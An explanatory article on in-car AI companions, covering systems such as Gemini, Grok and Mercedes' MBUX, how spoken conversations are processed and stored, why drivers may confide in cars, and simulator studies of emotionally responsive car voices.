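# AI companions in cars: emotional support, confiding and the privacy of what is said

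## What in-car AI companions are and how they work

An in-car AI companion is software that people in a car can talk to, at length and on any subject, through the car's microphones and speakers. It is either built into the car or runs on a phone that the driver has connected. Companies sell it mostly for practical tasks such as finding restaurants, reading out messages or turning up the heating, but it will also talk about personal problems, such as a failing marriage, for as long as the journey lasts.

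Earlier voice assistants could not do this because they matched the driver's words against a fixed set of requests, each tied to one action such as calling a contact or setting the temperature. Anything outside the set failed. Buntz (2025) reported in *Mercedes shifts from “voice commands” to “agentic copilots”* that Mercedes-Benz rated its older system as good at about 20 predefined tasks and brittle beyond them. Google Assistant, which has been built into some cars since 2020, also needed precise commands to work reliably, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

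An assistant built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, does not need a list of expected phrases. It can produce an open-ended reply to almost anything a person types or says. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) gives the example of a driver who remarks that it is foggy and freezing in the car, and the assistant turns up the heat and switches on the defroster. Engineers don't have to anticipate such remarks for the assistant to respond, so it will also reply to a driver who says that the house has felt empty since the funeral.

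### The systems on sale in December 2026

Google's assistant, Gemini, probably has the widest reach. It runs in cars either through Android Auto, which uses the driver's phone with the car's screen, microphones and speakers, or through "Google built-in", which is Google software in the car itself. *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026) reports that more than 250 million Android Auto-compatible cars are on the road and that more than 100 models from 16 brands have the built-in version. These figures cover cars that could run Gemini and are little guide to how many people hold conversations with it on the road. Google began replacing the old Assistant with Gemini in built-in cars on 30 April 2026, starting with English in the United States. Older cars get Gemini as a software update.

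Google has a separate mode for free conversation, Gemini Live, which a driver opens by saying "Hey Google, let's talk" and can interrupt mid-reply. Google's help page *Chat with Gemini in your car* suggests harmless topics such as trivia and quantum theory. An earlier Google announcement, *Driving just got more productive — and fun — with Gemini and more*, gives a more personal example, in which a driver asks how to raise a promotion with the boss and then what time of day would be best for it. The driver is asking for advice rather than comfort, but Google evidently expects people to bring their own worries into the car. Gemini gives shorter answers in the car than on the phone, to limit distraction, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini finally comes to Android Auto, bringing smarter AI to your car*.

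The largest recent change came on 20 October 2026, when Google extended a feature called Personal Intelligence to both kinds of car. With the user's permission, it lets Gemini draw on their email, calendar, photos and previously visited places. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks for directions to "my doctor's appointment" and gets the address from a calendar invitation. The feature is for adults only, and built-in cars give personalised answers only while the user is in the car with a paired phone (Bizzaco, 2026, *Android Auto Just Got A Big New Update Drivers Should Know About*). Google has also announced a version that will make unprompted suggestions, such as sending a friend the address of a class after the friend texts to ask, according to *Android Auto’s next Gemini upgrade is leaving non-Pixel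 phones behind* (Keverenge, 2026). In mid-November it had no release date, and Google had promised it only for its own Pixel phones.

Tesla put a chatbot in the car and gave it commands later, whereas Google added conversation to an existing command system. The chatbot, Grok, is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and when it arrived in July 2025 it could talk but could not operate any part of the car. According to Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update*, Grok gained navigation, then a spoken wake-up phrase in spring 2026, then phone calls, music, climate control and the glovebox that summer. *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* (Bailey, 2026) reports that in September Tesla let drivers connect Grok to their email, calendar and files. Subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan can also have it order coffee or prepare a work document, according to The News International's *Tesla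 adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

Grok also gives the user the most choice of character. The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* lists fourteen modes. Seven are standard (Assistant, Language Tutor, Therapist, Storyteller, Meditation, Doc and Conspiracy), two are for children, and five are for adults only (Unhinged, Sexy, Motivation, Romantic and Argumentative). The user picks a voice separately, such as Eve, a "soothing" female voice, or Rex, a calm male one. A driver can therefore set up a therapist with a soothing voice in a few taps, and the next person to use the car can switch it to Argumentative.

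In a fact sheet, Mercedes-Benz calls its MBUX Virtual Assistant a "digital companion" that is "easy to talk and always there". Much of the assistant is a rebranded version of Google's Gemini. Google (2025) announced a version of Gemini tuned for carmakers, and Mercedes-Benz was among the first to adopt it, beginning with the CLA. IMD, a Swiss business school, also lists ChatGPT as a component of the Mercedes operating system, so a given reply may come from Gemini or ChatGPT. The assistant can hold a conversation of many turns and answer follow-up questions.

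Electrek notes that assistants of this kind are now standard in China, even in cheaper cars. The best-known example is Nomi, from the electric carmaker NIO. Nomi has a small round head on the dashboard, with animated eyes, that turns towards whoever is speaking. NIO added a large language model to it in 2024. Apple arrived later with Siri AI, which works through CarPlay, Apple's counterpart to Android Auto. Bizzaco describes Siri AI as still in beta, limited to recent iPhones and unavailable in the European Union and mainland China.

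### What happens to a spoken sentence

When a driver says, "I don't want to go home yet," the cabin microphones pick up the words along with tyre noise, the radio and anyone else who is talking. Software filters out what noise it can. With Android Auto, the car then sends the audio to the phone.

An in-car assistant should not start processing speech as a request until the driver starts it. In cars with Google built in, the driver can do this by saying the wake word, "Hey Google", tapping the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Tesla's wake word is "Hey Grok". The program that detects a wake word is usually small enough to run in the car or on the phone. It compares the last moment or two of sound with the pattern of the phrase and discards whatever does not match. In free conversation, the driver does not repeat the wake word before each remark, and the exchange continues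 until someone ends it, with "Stop" for Gemini Live or "Goodbye" for Grok. Until then, a passenger's aside can become part of the input as easily as the driver's own words.

Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. A car can do this on its own for short commands, but remote servers usually handle open conversation. Two problems at this stage matter more for someone in distress than for someone searching for a restaurant. The software generally relies on a pause to judge when the speaker has finished, so it may cut off people who are upset and pause mid-sentence. The text also omits tone of voice, so "I'm fine" looks the same whether the driver is cheerful or crying. Some newer models process the sound directly and can in principle use tone.

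Before passing the driver's sentence to the language model, the system puts other text in front of it, including the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps the car's location or the contents of a calendar. A persona is generally also added as text, in the form of a written description of how the model should behave. Switching Grok from Storyteller to Therapist most likely changes that description and the style of the answers, but not the underlying model. The model then generates its reply a word or so at a time. It can also produce an instruction for other software in the car, so a driver who says "I don't want to go home yet" might well get a list of nearby cafés.

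The language model is the hardest part to run inside a car. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reports that the model xAI began rolling out to Teslas in June has 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. At one byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, but the computer behind a dashboard screen has only a few gigabytes, so the model runs elsewhere. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* confirms that conversations pass through xAI's servers. Tesla requires either its paid data connection or Wi-Fi, and the conversation cuts out if the car loses its signal, for example in a tunnel.

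Smaller models can run on board, but they are less capable. In April, Mercedes-Benz (2026) announced a partnership with Liquid AI to put such models into its North American cars, for an assistant that works "without dependence on the cloud". Where speech is processed affects privacy, but on-board processing alone does not guarantee that nothing is stored or sent on later.

Product descriptions are least clear about memory. A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, and it seems to follow a conversation only because the system resends the earlier turns each time. Mercedes-Benz means something close to this by "short-term memory". A more generous statement from Google and Mercedes-Benz, reprinted by Electric Cars Report (2025), describes users referring back to earlier information "throughout their drives", which could mean one journey or many. The fact sheet's wording favours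 the single-journey reading.

Persistent memory is information that an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. With it, an assistant could ask on Thursday about a quarrel the driver described on Monday. According to Tesla's question-and-answer page, *Grok*, users can sign in, which synchronises their conversation history across devices, or use a guest mode that needs no account. Users can go back to a saved history, but the page does not make clear whether Grok draws on it in new conversations.

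Google's Personal Intelligence differs from both because it can draw on information the driver never told the assistant. If the driver's calendar lists an appointment at a cancer clinic, Gemini can find it there. This improves its answers, but it also means Gemini may have access to things the driver has chosen not to mention in the car.

Finally, a speech synthesiser on the server or in the car turns the reply into sound, using the voice the user has picked. The whole process usually takes a second or two, so it can feel like talking to a person. Google warns parents that Gemini "can feel like a human".

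### Listener, confidant and therapist

The word "companion" covers several roles that people usually keep separate. Suppose a driver says they have been having panic attacks on the motorway for three weeks. A listener responds sympathetically, taking the fear seriously, perhaps asking what the attacks are like, and not changing the subject. A confidant does this and also keeps the secret. A therapist does both, within legal limits on secrecy, but must also assess the problem (how often the attacks happen, when they began, whether the driver is drinking or has thought of suicide), treat it by a recognised method, follow up to see whether the treatment is working, and answer to professional rules under which a patient can complain and a practitioner can lose a licence.

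Whether software can serve as a listener, a confidant or a therapist has to be judged on different evidence for each role. A transcript is most of what one needs to judge a listener, since anyone can read it and see whether the replies were kind and relevant. Current language models easily produce sympathetic sentences. Whether the assistant was a good confidant depends on what happens after the conversation, including where the recording goes, who else can open the account, and what the assistant brings up the next morning with the driver's partner in the car. A long memory may therefore make an assistant a worse confidant even if it helps it listen well. To judge it as a therapist, one would need to know whether, for example, a driver's panic attacks stopped, and who was responsible if they got worse.

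Companies' advertising mostly promises information, help or conversation, and none of the wording discussed here claims to treat mental illness. Tesla calls Grok "your AI companion" and promises "accurate and insightful responses", which is a claim about answering questions. Google calls Gemini a "driving co-pilot" and says that drivers should not rely on it for critical information. The Mercedes-Benz phrases are warm, but they promise company and conversation.

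Tesla's menu of modes includes a doctor and a "Therapist". EV Powered and Auto Express both describe the doctor mode as "genuinely designed" to respond to medical queries, and EV Powered attributes that to Tesla. The passages are so similar that they probably draw on the same company material, so they count as one report. Even if the description is accurate, responding to a medical query is less than assessing a patient. "Therapist" is a bolder label because it names a profession, and a driver in trouble could reasonably take it as an offer of help. But it appears in the same list as Storyteller and Conspiracy, and the label alone doesn't guarantee assessment, follow-up or anyone to complain to. When Grok reached Australia, WhichCar noted that Tesla had not explained how it moderates the adults-only modes, such as Romantic and Unhinged, while someone is driving.

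## Why people might confide in a car

Drivers may talk to the car about something personal even without opening Tesla's Therapist mode. Someone might ask for the quickest way home and then, stuck in traffic, mention that they don't much want to get there. The usual explanation is that the cabin feels private, the driver is often alone in it, talking there needs no eye contact, and a machine does not seem to judge. Researchers have mostly tested these ideas separately. The evidence on privacy comes from drivers, but nearly all the evidence on eye contact and judgement comes from laboratories and online chats, so applying it to cars requires some care.

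### The cabin as a private space

*Privacy preferences in automotive data collection* (Dowthwaite, Cook and Cox, 2024) examined car owners who mostly drive alone. *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (Li, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports that many of these owners saw the cabin as a private space. This made them warier of sensors there, although drivers were often willing to trade some data for a clear benefit such as safety. A sense of privacy may therefore encourage drivers to speak freely, but also make them angrier if they learn that a microphone was on.

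Li, Yu and Yang, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, interviewed 18 people for about 100 minutes each. They asked about cabin sensors, including cameras, microphones, radar and seat-pressure pads. They did not ask about conversational assistants, so the interviews offer evidence on whether people feel able to talk in a car, but little on whether they would talk to the car itself. Each participant considered a family car, a rental car and a ride-hailing trip, first as the car's owner and then as someone who only uses it.

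Seven of the 18 participants described the cabin as "semi-private" when they were alone in it. It is less secluded than home, because people outside can see in and may hear a raised voice, but it is private enough for things they would avoid in public, such as singing. One man said he would hate for a camera to record his terrible singing, and that he could not nap on his lunch break in front of a camera he couldn't switch off. Singing is very different from talking about a failing marriage, but people do both more readily when they feel unobserved.

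Who else was in the car affected what all 18 participants would accept. Some were more careful about sensors when travelling with people they cared about, because a microphone might pick up a friend's secrets as well as their own. With strangers, as in ride-hailing, participants already treated the cabin as semi-public and kept personal matters to themselves, so recording bothered them less. Recording could also help, as when a passenger complained after a ride-hailing driver refused to make a U-turn across a solid line, and an audio recording cleared the driver. An in-car assistant needs a microphone to work, but on this evidence people mind one most when they are alone or with someone close, which is also when they would be most likely to confide.

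Who owned or shared the car also mattered. A woman who shared her car with a roommate worried that he might be able to access the camera or microphone data, and she didn't want to know about his private moments either. Another participant had recently stopped sharing her car and felt more exposed because all the data was now about her. If the air-quality sensor detected smoke, anyone with the data would know that she smoked. A third ate lunch and made personal calls in the company car she drove between worksites, and did not want her employer to hear the calls. One renter often found strangers' phones still listed in a rental car's Bluetooth menu, some under their owners' real names, and wondered what other traces the next driver might find.

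Trust eased some of these concerns, perhaps more than it should have. People driving a relative's car tended to relax because they assumed the relative controlled the data and would not pass it on. Li and colleagues point out that even the owner may have little control over it, and several participants were surprised that anyone other than the owner had access. Most did not know how many microphones their cars had or where they were. They seem to have judged their privacy largely by who was in the car and who owned it, neither of which helps a driver much in judging a company that holds the conversation on a server.

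Some participants said they could hold back phone calls and personal remarks on a short ride in someone else's car but found this hard to keep up on a longer one. If that is generally true, drivers may also be less guarded with an assistant on a long journey than on a short one.

The participants were aged 22 to 34, mostly male, and had learned about cars largely in China and Canada. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth, through social media and at universities. Interviews like these can show that a consideration exists, for example that sharing a car with a roommate makes some people nervous of its microphone, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of 18 drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of missing a view held by one driver in ten, and this sample was not random. It also excludes everyone over 34, including retired people and most parents of teenagers, who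 may have quite different things to confide and different people to hide them from.

Other drivers may talk freely without believing that the cabin is private. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), a Rutgers University study, draws on 16 interviews with users of automated cars, who voiced few privacy worries specific to the car. It describes their attitude as resignation rather than resistance. A driver who assumes that companies collect everything anyway has little reason to be more guarded in the car than elsewhere.

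### Alone and out of sight

InsideEVs' *'Send Help'* points out that drivers spend hours alone in their vehicles, though it gives no figure. When drivers are alone, no passenger can overhear them. They may also talk to an assistant simply because nobody else is there.

Psychologists call the first of these effects "mere presence", meaning that people hold back when someone else is in the room, whatever that person does. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which pairs talked either face to face or by computer from separate rooms. Those in separate rooms felt more anonymous and disclosed more. A driver alone in a car is in a similar position, except that the car has a microphone.

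Parents are often advised to raise difficult subjects in the car, where parent and child are both looking at the road instead of each other. A listener's face gives constant feedback, and a speaker who sees a frown may soften the story or drop it. The evidence that this applies to conversations with machines is indirect. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, describes a study in which people had a counselling session with a chatbot and disclosed less when it had a visual cue on the screen, especially if its personality was introverted. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational user interfaces such as chatbots and voice assistants, cites a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. If these results hold in cars, people might confide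 more in a plain voice than in an assistant with a face, such as NIO's Nomi.

The lack of eye contact may be a reason to confide in a voice assistant rather than a person, but it cannot explain much about cars in particular, because people don't make eye contact with a voice assistant at home either.

### A listener that does not seem to judge

The idea that people tell machines what they hide from each other is much older than language models. In a 1973 study of suicide risk, people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them. Weisband and Kiesler pooled the research in 1996 and found that people revealed more about themselves to computers than through traditional methods, especially when the information concerned something illegal, unethical or stigmatising. They suggested that a computer creates "an illusion of privacy", in which answers seem to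 disappear into the machine. Gratch and colleagues, who review this work, also describe a survey technique without a computer, in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way even though they know someone will open the envelope later, so it seems to help that nobody reacts at the time.

Gratch, Lucas and their colleagues wanted to separate the effect of talking to a machine from the effect of believing that no person is watching. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a spoken interview with an animated figure on a screen, which asked about topics such as sleep and could nod or express sympathy. They told some participants that the figure was fully automatic, and others that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group,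 a person operated the figure in some sessions and a computer ran it in the rest.

Participants who believed that the figure was automatic reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how hard people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who really controlled the figure made no detectable difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

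The differences are modest. The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, so the larger number looks like a mistake. The analysis covers only 154 people. The team dropped sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, as well as everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the figure. The results therefore apply to people who accepted the experimenters' story. The questionnaires measured how comfortable people felt rather than what they revealed, so the scores don't fully support the report in USC Today, the university's news site, that people were more honest about their symptoms.

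The most useful result for cars may be that the real operator made no difference. If belief is what makes people confide, a driver who wrongly thinks that no human will ever hear a conversation should confide as readily as one who is right. Feeling comfortable talking to a machine would then be no evidence that the conversation is confidential. The effect may also fade with repeated use. Participants met the figure once and filled in the questionnaires straight afterwards, whereas a commuter would talk to the same assistant twice a day. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human grew more concerned with making a good impression over time.

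A newer experiment found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with either a doctor in the room, a doctor typing messages, or a chatbot. Everyone had the same script, in which the patient feels cut off from friends and family and then has to say whether they ever see or hear things that others don't. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot, and they were less willing to disclose to it (an average of 3.85) than to the doctor in the room (4.78).

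The typing doctor came in between, at 4.23, and the gap between that doctor and the chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the reluctance may have been about typing rather than machines. The comparison is also less clear because people in the typing-doctor group tended to agree that they had been chatting with a machine, at 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Nobody in the experiment had a real secret at stake.

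The two experiments need not contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Gratch and colleagues compared an animated figure with the same figure plus a hidden observer, while Alsaad and colleagues compared a chatbot with an ordinary doctor. A driver deciding whether to tell the car or wait and tell a friend faces a choice closer to the one in the second experiment. What the driver wants to talk about also matters. Someone who hears voices may well want a person who can do something about it, while someone ashamed of a debt may only want to say it aloud.

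Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied everyday emotional experiences rather than medical ones. They analysed the expectations of 1,894 people who had recalled something that affected them in the past month. On average, people expected a human listener to be more judgmental than an AI, by 0.71 standard deviations, but also more supportive, by 0.43. They expected the AI to be somewhat more confidential (0.17) and its advice to be about as good. Expectations of support and of judgement both helped predict which listener a person chose. People who chose a human did not expect that human to be any more judgmental than the AI, so the idea of a machine that doesn't judge seems to attract only some people.

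In two of the studies, participants then had a five-minute text chat with either a human or an AI, assigned at random. They rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had originally chosen the AI. This suggests that a driver who asked for directions may not value an assistant's sympathy.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* notes that some people hold back because they feel judged by chatbots too. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants liked not burdening a human listener with their troubles, and some liked a chatbot that carried on from an earlier conversation. Others were uneasy that it had kept their answers. Drivers could be divided in the same way over a car that remembers their conversations.

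*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI than to a human after a deep conversation, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The AI's replies contained more apparent self-disclosure, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Drivers know they are talking to software, so the AI's advantage probably shrinks or disappears in a car. But confiding may not require closeness. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study by Ho and colleagues of 98 people on an online chat platform, in which those who disclosed to a chatbot benefited emotionally as much as those who disclosed to a person. Talking about feelings helped participants in a way that talking about facts did not.

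### What drivers say they want

Even in the right conditions, drivers need something to confide. In *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles*, Berens, Kitting and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people for a university in Vienna. About half were new drivers aged 18 to 24, and half were experienced daily commuters. The emotional triggers they mentioned most often were time pressure, aggressive behaviour by other drivers, and the mood a driver brings into the car from work or home, which the researchers call "emotional preload". Some also mentioned police, breakdowns and arguments with passengers.

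Emotional preload is the trigger that best fits confiding. Anger at a tailgater usually passes within minutes and calls for little conversation, but a driver who has just left a disciplinary meeting may have half an hour alone to think about it. The interviews give some reason to believe that people have things to talk about in the car, but they do not show that people want to discuss them with the car, and many answers suggest that they do not. Nine participants raised data protection or uncertainty about what the system would store, and six feared misuse, surveillance or a feeling of being observed. Five insisted on being able to turn such a system off completely, and four wanted a physical way to "pull the plug". Four doubted that AI could be authentic or capable of emotion.

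The largest survey here covers practical uses of in-car assistants. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *In-car voice assistants*, Lind Jonsson and Högman Möller (2024) sent questions to 400 people who test cars for Volvo and received 171 replies, 139 from Sweden and 32 from the United States. Of the respondents, 56% said they were very or extremely likely to use an assistant in the car to give feedback, ask questions or report problems. The scenarios concerned warning lights, strange noises and functions that didn't work. Respondents who already used voice assistants did so mainly for navigation (79%) and for calls and messages (about 70%). The survey therefore provides some evidence that drivers want an assistant to help them with the car, but almost none about whether they want to confide in one.

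The Americans were more familiar with voice assistants than the Swedes, but they generally rated the problems as less important and were less inclined to use an assistant for them. Only four differences between the countries were statistically significant, though, and with about 50 questions, chance alone would produce two or three. The respondents were also Volvo employees. More than three-quarters were men, and about 85% were 45 or older, almost the reverse of the Simon Fraser group in age. Because they had volunteered to test their employer's cars, they were probably more comfortable with new technology than most drivers, but some still worried about unauthorised listening and where their data would end up. They were only moderately keen on an assistant that starts conversations itself, and said they would not enjoy it if it disturbed them.

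Other drivers don't want to talk to a car. *Yes AI is clever, but I don't want a conversation*, Barker's June 2026 opinion column for Auto Express, connects this with growing frustration at over-complicated cabins. The column gives one editor's view, but the wider public does not seem eager for conversation either. Lind Jonsson and Högman Möller cite a YouGov poll in which 35% of British people had used a voice assistant in a car, 9% used one often, and 38% were interested in having one in their next vehicle. The majority did not express interest even in an assistant for ordinary tasks.

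None of these surveys gives the share of drivers who discuss personal matters with a car, or with a chatbot on their phone while driving. Shi and colleagues cite the nearest figures, which cover AI use in general. About 25% of people report having used AI for emotional support, while industry reports class roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose models as emotional support. These figures can differ so much because the first counts people who have ever done it and the second counts conversations. Neither shows how often it happens while driving, because people may avoid such talk at the wheel or save it for the journey.

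Press stories don't fill the gap. InsideEVs describes a TikTok clip, viewed about 4,700 times, in which a woman films her husband seeking advice on home audio equipment from their Tesla and asks whether anyone else's husband talks to the car like a "bestie". The article presents the clip as a glimpse of emotional relationships with machines, but it is evidence only that one man spoke to his car in a friendly way and that his wife found it funny enough to post.

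People's preferences may also change once an assistant has answered them kindly. Shi and colleagues found that a single five-minute chat with an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a human and not got one. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. Researchers had arranged these chats, which were in text, so the shift may be weaker in a car, where most requests are about routes and music. Still, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an online companionship forum which found that many people who come to rely on AI for support first came across it while using a general-purpose chatbot for something else. Gemini and Grok now give drivers such a chatbot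 in the car.

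## Experiments with emotionally responsive car voices

Researchers were testing car voices that respond to a driver's mood well before Gemini or Grok arrived in cars. Most use driving simulators, mock-ups of a car with a simulated road, where people can drive while angry or sad without endangering anyone. The experiments measure some combination of whether drivers like the voice, feel better after hearing it, and drive better with it. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others, since a driver may enjoy a voice that doesn't relieve their sadness, or stay in lane while still sad.

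### Matching the driver's mood

A much-cited early experiment came from Stanford University and a Toyota research centre. Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, recruited 40 adults through a temporary employment agency and showed them about five minutes of film and television clips, happy ones for half the group and sad or disturbing ones for the other half. Everyone then drove a course in a PlayStation racing game for 15 to 20 minutes while a recorded "Virtual Passenger" called Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking what they thought about while driving. They could choose whether to answer. Half of each group heard the remarks in an energetic, happy voice, and half heard the same words in a subdued, sad one.

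Drivers had, on average, less than half as many accidents when the car's voice matched their mood as when it didn't. The paper presents this difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 4.10 falls just short of 4.11, the usual 5% threshold for a sample of this size. With about ten people in each combination of mood and voice, a few bad drivers could have changed the result. To test attention, the researchers also told participants to sound their horn whenever they heard another horn. Those with a matching voice tended to respond faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also rated themselves as more alert and talked more to Chris, the car's voice.

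The experiment had no group that drove without a voice, so it cannot show whether the matching voice helped or the mismatched voice did harm. A cheerful remark about a lighthouse may have irritated drivers who had just watched a series of upsetting clips. The paper also gives no measure of mood after the drive, so it is not evidence that the sad voice consoled anyone. *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005) describes the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one result.

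BMW researchers later compared a sympathetic voice with other ways of responding to an upset driver. In *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*, Braun, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked 30 BMW employees to write down a personal experience that had made them very angry, and another 30 to write down one that had made them very sad. Each person then took five simulated drives behind another car on a motorway, and began each drive by retelling the story aloud for five minutes. For privacy, the researchers cut the sound link to the control room during the retelling.

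On one drive the car then did nothing. On the others, it did one of the following:

- changed the colour of a light strip under the dashboard
- showed an angry or sad face on the screen
- told drivers that they seemed distracted and offered them the radio
- asked whether they were all right, added "sometimes I feel the same way", and offered them music.

Drivers ranked the sympathetic voice first, though by a small margin, and it was the only response they rated as significantly more pleasant than no response. Nineteen people preferred it to the ordinary voice, but 17 noticed no difference between the two and 12 disliked it. Some found both voices paternalistic.

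The evidence that the sympathetic voice made drivers feel better is weaker. Anger and sadness faded during the drives even when the car did nothing. They faded most with the sympathetic voice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Heart rate and skin measurements did not differ significantly between the car's responses either. Both voices also offered the radio, so any benefit may have come partly from the song. Neither voice significantly affected driving, but the light strip made lane-keeping significantly worse.

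The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the sympathetic voice as the approach that "improves negative states best". *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review that Braun co-wrote, also credits it with "improving effects on Sadness and Anger" and leaves out the caveat. The same review cites a study of 20 drivers in which an angry tone of voice made them more alert, which may be useful on the road but is hardly comforting.

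Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because neither voice could hold a conversation. Chris made the same remarks whatever the driver said, and the BMW voice could do little more than put the radio on. Neither system had to work out how the driver felt, since the researchers had induced the mood. The results concern the effects of a tone of voice and a kind phrase, which are very different from an assistant that can discuss someone's divorce.

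### Open conversation

The closest test of a present-day assistant comes from Virginia Tech, where Bond, Choe and colleagues recruited 40 drivers with an average age of 24 for *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025). Each driver took three drives of about 15 minutes in a moving simulator, in varying order. Every drive included four hazards or annoyances, such as a child stepping into the road or a driver honking from behind.

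One drive had no assistant. On another, a scripted voice made a sympathetic remark after each hazard. On the third, drivers had CARA, an assistant based on ChatGPT, which made the same scripted remarks but would also talk about anything once the driver said "Hey, CARA". A human operator triggered the remarks for both assistants, so any difference between the two should come from the open conversation or its novelty, not the sympathy.

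The table gives the average results. In the first three rows, lower numbers mean steadier driving. The last column shows whether CARA differed significantly from the alternatives.

| Measure | No assistant | Scripted voice | CARA | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Variation in forward acceleration | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 | Yes |
| Variation in sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 | Yes |
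| Positive mood | 23.78 | 24.49 | 27.33 | No |
| Negative mood | 19.56 | 19.73 | 19.62 | No |
| Competence | – | 4.29 | 5.03 | Yes |
| Seeming alive | – | 2.62 | 3.07 | Yes |
| Emotional trust | – | 2.63 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trust in its reliability | – | 4.64 | 4.82 | No |
| Warmth | – | 3.67 | 4.17 | No |
| Likeability | – | 3.75 | 3.97 | No |
| Seeming human | – | 2.61 | 2.87 | No |
| Perceived intelligence | – | 3.51 | 3.79 | No |
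| Perceived safety | – | 3.44 | 3.72 | No |
| Discomfort | – | 2.01 | 2.12 | No |

People drove more steadily with CARA than with the scripted voice or no assistant. Of the 21 figures the team calculated (the average, maximum and variability of seven driving variables), only four differed overall, all of them measures of variability. For one of the four, steering force, pairwise comparisons showed no difference between conditions. Steadier driving is not necessarily safer, and the paper reports no crash counts or reaction times to the hazards.

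The evidence for an effect on mood is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Positive mood was highest with CARA, but the differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Negative mood hardly changed. The researchers had not put anyone in a bad mood beforehand, so there may have been little negative feeling to relieve. But they chose the hazards partly because these can provoke anger and frustration, and drivers who heard sympathetic remarks about the hazards felt no less negative than drivers who heard nothing.

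Of the 39 people who gave a usable answer, 25 liked the drive with CARA best, 12 preferred no assistant and two preferred the scripted voice. CARA scored significantly better on three of the ten rating scales, including emotional trust, which is probably the most relevant to confiding. It had no clear advantage in warmth or likeability over the scripted voice, which could not converse. The ratings are fairly high for an assistant that did not adequately handle about 35% of requests. None of the participants had talked to ChatGPT while driving before, so some of the appeal may wear off.

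Participants could talk about anything, and the researchers counted 251 questions and comments, excluding replies to the sympathetic remarks. The largest group, 98, consisted of general questions, such as what degree an astronaut needs, and another 63 concerned the road or the route. The researchers classed 18 as personal, but 14 of these were small talk, such as asking CARA about its hobbies. The other four were personal thoughts or observations, including "I miss painting" and "I'm just tired right now". People may well say more in their own cars than in a laboratory with a microphone clipped to them. But the steadier driving was observed almost entirely while people chatted about trivia, and talking about a bereavement might affect driving differently.

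CARA may also have helped simply by keeping people alert. The European Transport Safety Council's article *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated late-night drives. Researchers compared doing nothing, two ways of listening to a voice assistant, repeating its phrases, and answering its questions. Repeating and answering worked best, with drivers feeling less sleepy and keeping to their lane more steadily, even though repeating a phrase involves no sympathy. Something similar may have happened in the Virginia Tech drives, since they had no turns and one participant asked CARA what to do when bored in traffic.

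### Assistants that speak first

CARA mostly waited for the driver to start a conversation. Other researchers want the car to start it, because an upset driver may not think to ask for help. In *An empirical study on the effect of a driving companion bot*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed a bot to comment when something on the road makes a driver angry. They reasoned that a passenger can calm an angry driver but is not always there.

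Drivers do not necessarily welcome emotionally responsive car voices. *An Exploratory Study on the Impacts of Voice-Based Conversational Agents* (Shin, Ko and colleagues, 2025) compared four assistants in a simulator. A task agent offered practical help, such as playing music or adjusting the temperature. A social agent made small talk, a companion agent did both, and a control agent spoke only when given a command. *Driving Force?*, an article in the Stevens Institute of Technology's Stevens News, reports that 24 drivers took part. Seven others then tried a more natural-sounding version. Hyundai co-sponsored the work.

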